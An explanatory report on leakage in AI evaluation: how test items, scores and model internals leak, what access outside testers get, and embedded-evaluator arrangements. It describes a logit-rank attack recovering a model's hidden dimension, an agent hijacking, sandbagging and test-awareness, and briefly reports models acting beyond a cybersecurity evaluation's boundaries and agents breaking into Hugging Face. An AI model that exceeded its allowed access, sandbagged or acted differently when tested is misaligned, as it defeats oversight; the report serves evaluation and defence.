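# Query access and held-out test sets in AI evaluation and red-teaming: what can leak and how much

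## What do query access, held-out sets and leakage mean?

AI evaluation means testing an AI model by giving it tasks and grading what it produces. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for turning the grades into a score. The companies that build models run benchmarks on their own products, but customers and governments also want results from outsiders, who often have no copy of the model. These outsiders instead test it over the internet by sending prompts to the company's servers and receiving answers. This means they must send the company every test question, even though the questions become much less useful once the company has them, because a model can memorize the answers. The company may also want to keep the model's workings private, but every answer reveals something about them.

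The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *query access* as an attacker's ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations. The definition refers to an attacker because it comes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), but an honest examiner needs the same ability.

### Who queries what

Four roles recur in this field, and one organisation can hold several of them.

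- The evaluator owns the test and reports the result.
- The developer built the model and often runs the servers through which the test has to pass.
- A tester is whoever sends queries to the model in order to judge it. This includes red-teamers, who probe a system adversarially to find its vulnerabilities.
- A submitter is whoever sends models or answers to a scoring server and sees scores come back. It can be a person or an AI agent.

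Two organisations sometimes share the evaluator's role, as in the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July with three tests and results from a single model. Outside "data providers" supply the datasets, "model providers" submit the models, and NIST hosts the tests and publishes the scores.

A query can go to either the model or the scoring server. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the usual kind of scoring server, used in machine-learning competitions on platforms such as Kaggle. Everyone can download the test questions, but the organiser keeps the correct answers. A submission is a list of proposed answers, one per question, and the server returns a score. Participants may submit repeatedly.

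Each test question or task is an item, and its correct answer is a label. A held-out set consists of items, labels or both that the evaluator keeps from the developer so that nobody can fit the model to them. The idea is as old as machine learning benchmarks. Organisers split the data in two, let model builders use the training part however they like, and rank the models on the rest. Held-out sets differ in how much they hide. A Kaggle competition of the kind just described hides only the labels, while NIST's new programme hides the items too. The items in a semi-private set are unpublished, but the evaluator sends them to outside companies' servers whenever it tests their models.

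In a hypothetical test, an evaluator writes 100 yes-or-no questions and publishes neither the questions nor the answers. The evaluator can send the questions to a model on the developer's servers and grade the replies itself. Alternatively, developers can submit a model to the evaluator's scoring server, where the evaluator runs it in-house and returns a score out of 100. A model that guesses at random should score about 50.

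### Three directions of leakage

Leakage means that information about hidden items, labels or model internals reaches a party that was not meant to have it. It can happen in three directions, and who it harms depends on the direction.

| Flow | How it happens | Who is harmed, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Test items to the developer | The tester queries the model on the developer's servers, and the questions arrive with the queries | The evaluator loses a costly test; rival developers and readers of the results get a distorted comparison |
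| Labels to the submitter | The scoring server returns scores, which depend on the hidden answers | Readers mistake a fitted score for a better model; submitters who did not exploit the scores lose rank |
| Model internals to the tester | The model's outputs carry traces of how it works | The developer loses secrets; its users may face attacks built on what the outputs revealed |

Test items reach the developer without anyone doing anything clever. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares this with a school-leaving exam. Human candidates remember little of the exam and are unlikely to spread it widely. But to test a model behind an API (the interface through which outside programs call it), the evaluator must send it the full text of every question, so each call gives the developer a chance to log the question, store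 it, or let it slip into later training data. The labels stay with the evaluator, but this offers limited protection, because a developer holding our 100 yes/no questions could pay a few experts to answer them.

Whether the developer receives the test items depends on where the model runs. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) sets out the options according to who has to trust whom. With an API, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on the test items. If the developer hands over the model or has published it, the evaluator can run the test on its own machines without sending the items to anyone, but the developer then has to trust the evaluator to run the test correctly.

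*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) surveyed research papers that had tested closed models. According to a summary by Rajore and colleagues, 42% of the papers reviewed may have passed test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under terms that did not rule out reuse, for a total of about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The survey's count does not show how many of these samples were used in training.

A scoring server can leak labels it never shows, because each score depends on them. If our server returns 100, the submitter learns that all its answers were right and so has the whole key. A score of 0 also reveals the whole key, because on a yes/no test the submitter need only reverse each answer. Each of the 99 scores in between rules out fewer of the possible keys, but still rules out some. As Blum and Hardt point out, any later submission may draw on what earlier scores revealed about the withheld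 labels.

Information about the model can also leak the other way, to the tester. Developers of closed models generally want to keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) private, but keeping them on a locked server does not stop all leakage. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* explains that attackers with only public access can extract information about a model and use its answers to map its weak points. How much a tester can learn depends on the depth of access, which ranges from black-box (outputs only) through grey-box (some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word) to white-box (weights, activations and gradients).

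### The four settings of a leakage protocol

An evaluation protocol is the set of procedures for a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes in the protocol the choice of items, the format of prompts, the way of querying the model and the scoring of its outputs. A leakage protocol is the part that governs who learns what. Its four settings are who may query, how often, what each query returns, and what the parties keep afterwards.

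Existing programmes limit who may query, how often, what comes back and what the parties keep. NIST's new evaluation is open to anyone who can abide by its participation agreement. Kaggle restricts how often a team can resubmit and, to some extent, the numerical precision of the scores it returns. NIST's rules for its separate GenAI challenges require participants to stop using all NIST-supplied data once a challenge ends. The equivalent on the developer's side is zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store the transcript, which is the full record of a customer's queries and the answers to them.

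A setting that blocks one flow of information can be useless against another. A cap on the number of queries does almost nothing to keep test items from the developer, because a single run of our test sends all 100 questions. Zero data retention addresses that leak if the provider honours it, but it doesn't limit what a submitter learns from a scoring server, because the submitter sees the score as soon as the server returns it.

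### What one score is worth

Suppose a model gets 50 of the 100 questions in the secret test right. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 50%, but people usually want to know how well it would do on questions of this kind in general. NIST calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The test can only estimate generalized accuracy, because its questions are a sample and a different 100 would have produced a somewhat different score.

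The standard error measures how much scores vary from one such sample to another. For a test with right-or-wrong items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives it as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of items. With s = 0.5 and n = 100 this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb, a range of two standard errors either side takes in the true value about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% is compatible with a generalized accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 60%. A rival that scores 54 on the same test has not shown that it is better.

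Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists tests of 641, 3,000 and 10,000 trials. On a right-or-wrong test with 10,000 items, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be half a percentage point. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which fails if, for example, ten of them concern the same passage of text.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals of this type on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets all 100 questions right, s = 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were known to be perfect. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that did well in the paper's comparisons, gives roughly 96% to 100%. At 50 out of 100 the two methods nearly agree, so the figure of 5 points is still reasonable.

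### Why the second score is different

All of this holds if the developer settled on the model before seeing any score from the test. The model's score is then an unbiased estimate. It may be too high or too low on any one set of 100 questions, but it is right on average across all the sets the evaluator might have drawn.

If the developer tests two versions of a model that are both guessing and keeps the one that scores higher, the expected score of the version it keeps is nearly 53 instead of 50, provided their errors are unrelated. With twenty versions it is about 59 (both figures use the normal approximation). On 100 fresh questions, the chosen version's expected score would be 50 again. This is overfitting to the test, a gain on the particular items that does not carry over to new items of the same kind.

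Each of the twenty scores was correct and, on its own, unbiased, but picking the highest favors versions that got lucky. An evaluator who knows there were twenty versions can allow for this effect, as long as the developer fixed them all in advance.

The problem gets worse when queries are adaptive, meaning that the submitter uses earlier answers to choose the next query. Suppose the developer slightly changes the version that scored 59 and submits it as number twenty-one. Although this new version has never been scored or picked as the best of a batch, its expected score is still close to 59 because it repeats the earlier version's lucky answers. Its real accuracy is still 50. If the developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, each round adds more luck to the score.

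Blum and Hardt write the adaptive case as f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_(t−1), R_(t−1)). Here f_t, the model submitted at step t, is the output of some procedure A that takes all earlier models and their scores R as inputs. Those scores came from the hidden test set, so the new model depends on the test set too. The usual guarantee no longer applies, because it covers models chosen independently of the test set. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this a closed feedback loop between practitioner and test set.

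A developer can overfit to a held-out set without acting in bad faith. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same mistake in ordinary statistics, in which an analyst uses the data to select promising variables, then runs a textbook significance test on the same data as if the variables had been given from the start. The resulting significance level ignores the other analyses the analyst could have chosen. An experimenter can avoid this by writing down the analysis before looking at the data, but a developer who tunes a model week by week against the same leaderboard has, in effect, given up that option. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that adaptive reuse "can easily lead to overfitting to the holdout set itself". Mathematical bounds describe how quickly the error can grow with the number of queries.

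### Seeing the questions and seeing the marks

People use "training on the test" both when a model has learned from leaked items and when its builders have used repeated test scores to guide their decisions. Hardt and Recht discuss the reuse of test sets under the heading of "training on the testing data". But the two situations are different. The first is like a student getting hold of the exam paper, and the second is like a student resitting the same exam thirty times and hearing only the mark.

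In the case of the exam paper, the 100 questions, perhaps with answers, enter the model's training data. One round of training may be enough for a perfect score based on memory. Rajore and colleagues also count translations and other transformed versions of test data as contamination. Memorization can show up directly in a model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, was asked to solve one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval. It answered, then wrote out the next four problems with their reference solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble". Across repeated runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval. HumanEval is public, but a leaked secret test set could end up in training data in the same way.

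With repeated scores, no question enters the training data. The developers try a change, check the score, and keep the change if the score went up. Some of the gain will be real improvement and some will be luck on these 100 items, and the developers can't separate the two from the score alone. Because the model hasn't trained on the questions, it has nothing to recite, so evidence of this leakage has to come from fresh items, on which the lucky part of the gain disappears.

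*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* similarly distinguishes "benchleaking", where test examples enter training, from "benchmaxxing", where a developer optimises for a benchmark without training on its test examples, for instance by writing similar practice examples or guessing what the grader rewards. Using hidden-set scores to guide development also counts as benchmaxxing under this definition, though the paper doesn't list it as an example. The paper's evidence for benchmaxxing is less direct than its evidence for benchleaking. On 89 coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts on the original versions and 62.5% after the requirements or starting code were changed. The 13-point drop is consistent with overfitting to the familiar versions, but it would also appear if the altered tasks were harder.

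Leakage of the questions and leakage through scores need different remedies. Deleting transcripts or running the model on the evaluator's own machines protects the questions, but the scores still give the developer as much information as before. Reporting fewer or coarser scores slows a developer who keeps adjusting a model based on its results, but has no effect on one who already has the questions.

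## What access to a model do outside testers get?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third-party assessments of AI models mostly rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that give testers more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. "External testing" can therefore mean anything from a week of prompting to months of work inside the company.

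Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three dimensions: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They focus on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. They base their account of current practice on public reports and note that the access companies actually give may differ.

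### What testers can do with the model

A tester with no access before release has to use the finished product like any other customer, with its safeguards in place. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that scan prompts and answers and block suspicious ones. If the product doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. Any problem the tester does find is already in a product the public can use.

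Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account may send, also make rare behavior harder to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts. A tester limited to 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

A tester with black-box access before release still sees only outputs, but the developer can offer more than one version of the model to query. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse requests. The developer can also switch off the classifiers or supply checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. By sending the same requests with the safeguards on and then off, a tester can measure separately what the model can do and how much of it the safeguards stop.

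Some testers also get the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A model may fail a task despite trying, or because it refused or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), and the chain of thought can help testers tell which happened. It is useful evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Black-box testers can't try every prompt, so their results depend on how well they draw out a model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger is a ten-digit number, a tester guessing at random would need billions of prompts to hit it.

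Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, most commonly log-probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j),

where z_i is the logit of token i. The log-probability is the logarithm of p_i. Suppose the model answers one of our 100 yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 0.7. A black-box tester who asks it 100 times gets a list of right and wrong answers, from which the estimate of that probability has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A grey-box tester can read 0.7 off a single reply. The shortcut works only if the model answers in one token without reasoning first, and it does nothing about the error that comes from having only 100 questions.

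Grey-box testers may also be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do if misused. Testers have wanted this kind of access for years. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR, examined GPT-4 before its 2023 launch. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team would have had to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

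With white-box access, testers can read and change activations (the numbers passing through the model as it runs) and compute gradients, which give the effect of a small change in any input or weight. A tester looking for a prompt that breaks the safeguards can use gradients to choose what to change in the prompt instead of guessing. Testers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations for signs of dishonesty, for example. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed.

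That evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the paper, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. Any estimate of how much such access would help with closed models is therefore an extrapolation, though a plausible one, since open and closed language models work in broadly similar ways.

### What testers are told, and how long they have

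Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer might disclose into four kinds: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can disclose each in more or less detail. For internal test results, the least it can offer is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts. With those, a tester could check whether the company had, for example, published only the results obtained with safeguards switched on.

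Access to training data matters because, as with benchmarks, a developer may have trained the model to do well on the test. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. He argues, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, that only access to records such as training data and evaluation logs can establish whether a model was trained to score well on it.

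Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a footnote in Charnock and colleagues, though their main text says one week. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, which is at least four times as long as these testers had.

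In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. For example, Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Finding out would take new experiments, and there is little time for those in a week.

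Giving testers more time also has drawbacks. The company has to assign staff to them, the release may be delayed, and the model may change so much in those 20 days that the version tested is no longer the version released.

The three dimensions interact. Documentation is of little use to a tester who has no time to read it. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because each query yields more information. But a tester who has the full training data and only black-box access to the model may still miss a backdoor.

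### What counts as "appropriate" access

The Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and says this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. It does not specify what access each of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
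| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how tokens are sampled, log-probabilities and classifier responses | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to classifiers |
| Information | Topics in the training data; standing instructions to the model; assertions about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | AL1 plus tool and sampling settings and detailed internal test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
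| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |
| Proposed match in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is the paper's interpretation of the Code. For example, the Code says that evaluators who monitor a model after release should get its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. From this, the paper infers that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. That seems reasonable, but a company could dispute it. The paper also warns that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" doesn't guarantee compliance with the Code.

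The levels don't always match actual practice. The testers of Sonnet 4.5 had less time than AL1, the intended minimum, calls for. AL2 is meant to be the state of the art, but some of its precedents, including OpenAI's provision of log-probabilities and fine-tuning, date from 2022 and 2023. These precedents support the paper's view that developers can offer AL2 today, but they are weaker evidence that testers currently get it.

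According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations rather than fixed levels of access. One condition is that testers get enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are testing. Someone measuring how often a product refuses harmful requests may need only queries, while someone looking for hidden sabotage needs much more access. The standard also recommends that developers give testers, where relevant, their internal results and list of known vulnerabilities. This flexibility is useful, but it leaves developers and testers to argue over how much access is enough.

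Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the most capable. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

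The levels on the two scales don't correspond. A tester with AL3 access could examine every activation in a model and still have to rely on the company's claim that this is the model it uses.

### What companies have granted

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In 2025 the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI then found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

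UK AISI received more access. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of models with some protections lifted, internal policy documents, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. These are OpenAI's own accounts, but they describe specific, fixable flaws that would have been harder to find with only the public product.

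Weaker safeguards can cause problems during the test itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of these evaluations use custom configurations with lowered safeguards, and OpenAI attributed the incidents to testing configurations and controls combined with the models' growing abilities.

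METR reviewed documents alongside this testing. For its 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report. Document review reveals a lot about a company's reasoning but doesn't require access to the model.

The largest change came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators there "employee-like access". Both companies were under pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

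Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

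METR was the only evaluator on those terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrowly scoped work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which it pays directly and already had a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

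OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, who have narrower briefs:

- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which the model earns rewards for success.
- Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
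- Goodfire is analysing the internals of models during training.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, along with records of training runs that include the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised. According to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

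This is less access than employees get. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

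Testers who rely on interviews also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

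The pilots still give outside testers considerably more access than they had before. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, or more than the most basic information about training data. Apollo has four months and access to training datasets. Goodfire's project is close to white-box access, which nobody had piloted on a closed model as of January, although the project's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

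### When the tester knows more than it can publish

Giving an outside tester deeper access does not always give the public more evidence. In a separate study from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared the public and private versions of an August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

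Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The second reason is stronger because it would hold even for a company with no commercial interest in secrecy, but it doesn't count against showing the details to a tester who is bound to secrecy.

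### What a tester could learn about the model

Developers also worry about what testers can infer from a model's outputs. The best-known example is an attack, published by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2024, that recovers part of a model's architecture from the numbers the model returns.

In the standard design, the last step of a language model computes its logits as

z = W h.

Here h is the hidden state, a list of d numbers that summarises the text so far, and W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. Many developers keep d, the model's hidden dimension, secret because it indicates something about the model's size. Every list of logits the model can produce is a combination of the same d columns of W. An attacker who sends more than d varied prompts and stacks the resulting lists into a matrix will therefore find that only d of them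 are linearly independent. For example, 5,000 lists would reveal a hidden dimension of 4,096 in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Returning log-probabilities instead of logits does little to prevent this, because it shifts every number in a list by the same amount, which changes the number of independent lists by at most one.

Anthropic's agreement with METR puts model architecture off limits, but a tester who received full log-probabilities could infer this part of it. Any customer who received them could do the same, so the attack is a stronger reason to restrict the public product than to restrict a vetted tester under contract.

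Charnock and colleagues list other dangers. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, conceivably even its weights. A tester who has fine-tuned a model or studied its classifiers knows ways around the safeguards, and these would help an attacker if they leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

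### Limiting what testers learn

The main technical proposal is structured access, in which testers run certain analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This guards against theft of the model. It doesn't by itself stop the hidden-dimension attack, which uses only the numbers the interface returns, so the developer also has to choose those numbers carefully. For our yes-or-no test, the interface could return only the log-probabilities for "yes" and "no". The tester could still read off the 0.7, but lists with two entries can't show more than two independent directions, however many queries the tester sends. Tests that score longer answers would need more numbers and would reveal more.

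For documents, Charnock and colleagues borrow measures from other industries, such as reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file opened. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies in merger talks use a similar arrangement, known as a clean team, to let a few people examine a rival's secrets without passing them on to colleagues who could exploit them.

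Setting up such measures takes staff time, which developers cite as another reason to limit access. A shared standard like AEF-1 could save developers and testers from negotiating new terms for each test, and a dedicated liaison could take on some of the engineers' work.

Contracts are better at preventing deliberate disclosure than the spread of know-how, because testers remember what they read even after returning the documents. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. These would slow the spread through hiring, but not through an evaluator like METR, which was working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same autumn.

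## How does withholding test items protect a score?

Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to keep, in their case the test questions and answers. An informal 2023 test of GPT-4, which Truong and colleagues cite, shows why. The model solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten easy recent ones. The older problems had been online long enough to get into its training data, so its perfect score on them was weak evidence of how well it could program.

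### The argument and its premises

The case for withholding items has four steps:

1. A model can do well on a test because it is good at that kind of task, or because someone fitted it to those particular items, deliberately or not.
2. Fitting a model to the items takes information about them, whether that is the questions, the answers or earlier scores.
3. If the developer had none of this information, nobody fitted the model to the items.
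4. Apart from luck, then, the score reflects an ability that should carry over to other tasks of the same kind.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) measures overfitting to a test by the adaptivity gap, L_D(f) − L_S(f), where L_S(f) is the error rate of a model f on the test set S and L_D(f) is its error rate on the population of tasks from which the evaluator drew S. The guessing model that scored 59, the best of twenty, has an error rate of 41% on the test and 50% on the population, so its adaptivity gap is 9 percentage points.

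One of the argument's three premises is that the items stay unknown to the people and programs that build the model. Keeping the questions secret doesn't always achieve this, because the answer may be available elsewhere. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a secret mathematics test called FrontierMath, on which GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding an obscure paper is a useful research skill, but the author meant to test a different one.

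The items also have to resemble the tasks people care about, which secrecy doesn't ensure. When OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's lead mathematician expected the model to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts this and concludes that he and others had read too much into the score.

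Finally, few decisions can depend on the scores, because a developer can overfit to a secret test through its scores alone.

### Four degrees of withholding

| What the evaluator does | What this stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the questions but hides the labels | Copying the answer key | Working out the answers by hand; studying the questions; learning from returned scores |
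| Hides questions and labels, and runs the developer's model on its own machines | Reading, answering or training on the questions | Learning from returned scores; misuse of the model by the evaluator |
| Publishes some items and hides others of the same kind | Passing off a score fitted to the public items, because the hidden items should show a drop | Any leak from the hidden items; small gaps that a small hidden set can't detect |
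| Writes new items for each test | Memorizing earlier items; most of the benefit of earlier scores | Training on the pattern behind the items; differences in difficulty between rounds |

Hiding the labels works best when nobody can work them out from the test items, as when the task is to predict which customers will buy a product next month. It does little to protect school mathematics problems, because people who see the problems can solve them.

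People or programs can write new items. Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks that build questions from templates or add random variation, so that each model is tested on questions that are new to it. But if the program changes only the numbers in a word problem, a developer who recognises the template can generate thousands of practice examples. RealMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, is public, and its makers intend to refresh it periodically, according to *First Proof* (2026).

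Mathematics also allows a test with no secrets. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen from 652 on a website devoted to the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has found. Solutions must be formal proofs, which a computer can check, so the evaluator doesn't need an answer key. However, a developer can still target these 68 problems, and each problem stops being a clean test once someone publishes a solution.

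All four rows of the table assume that the evaluator can keep hidden items from the developer. This is often impossible with closed models, so ARC Prize, for example, has a semi-private tier between its public and private ones.

### Kaggle's two scores

Kaggle hides the labels and also limits how much a submitter can learn from scores. Roelofs and colleagues explain that Kaggle divides each test set into public and private parts and shuffles them together. Participants shouldn't be able to tell which questions belong to which part, so they answer all of them. The server scores both parts but shows only the public score, which determines a team's place on the leaderboard during the competition. Kaggle releases the private scores at the end, and these decide the winner.

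Suppose Kaggle ran our test with 30 public and 70 private questions. A participant submits twenty models that all guess, and keeps the one with the best public score. With so few public questions, that score would average about 67%. The same model's expected score on the private questions would be 50%, because the participant had no feedback on those questions.

Withholding test items protects the final ranking but not the one participants see during the competition. Blum and Hardt note that Kaggle's forums contained many complaints that public scores were inflated compared with the final ones, although Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting overall.

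The organiser must also decide how many items to put in each part. In the TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge, 3,171 items were public and 155,365 were private. The standard error is therefore at most about 0.9 percentage points for the public score and 0.13 for the private one. Keeping most items private makes the final result more precise but gives participants noisier feedback, and they end up fitting the noise.

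The design has weak points. Participants have the private questions from the start, so they can adapt a model to them even without the labels, though Roelofs and colleagues assume that this rarely had a large effect. The public and private questions also need to be alike, and in a competition on detecting robot surfaces the organisers confirmed that theirs were not quite comparable. If the two sets differ, a drop from the public to the private score might reflect that difference instead of overfitting. The winner's private score is also the highest of many, so it probably includes some luck even though nobody saw it in advance.

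### Handing the model over

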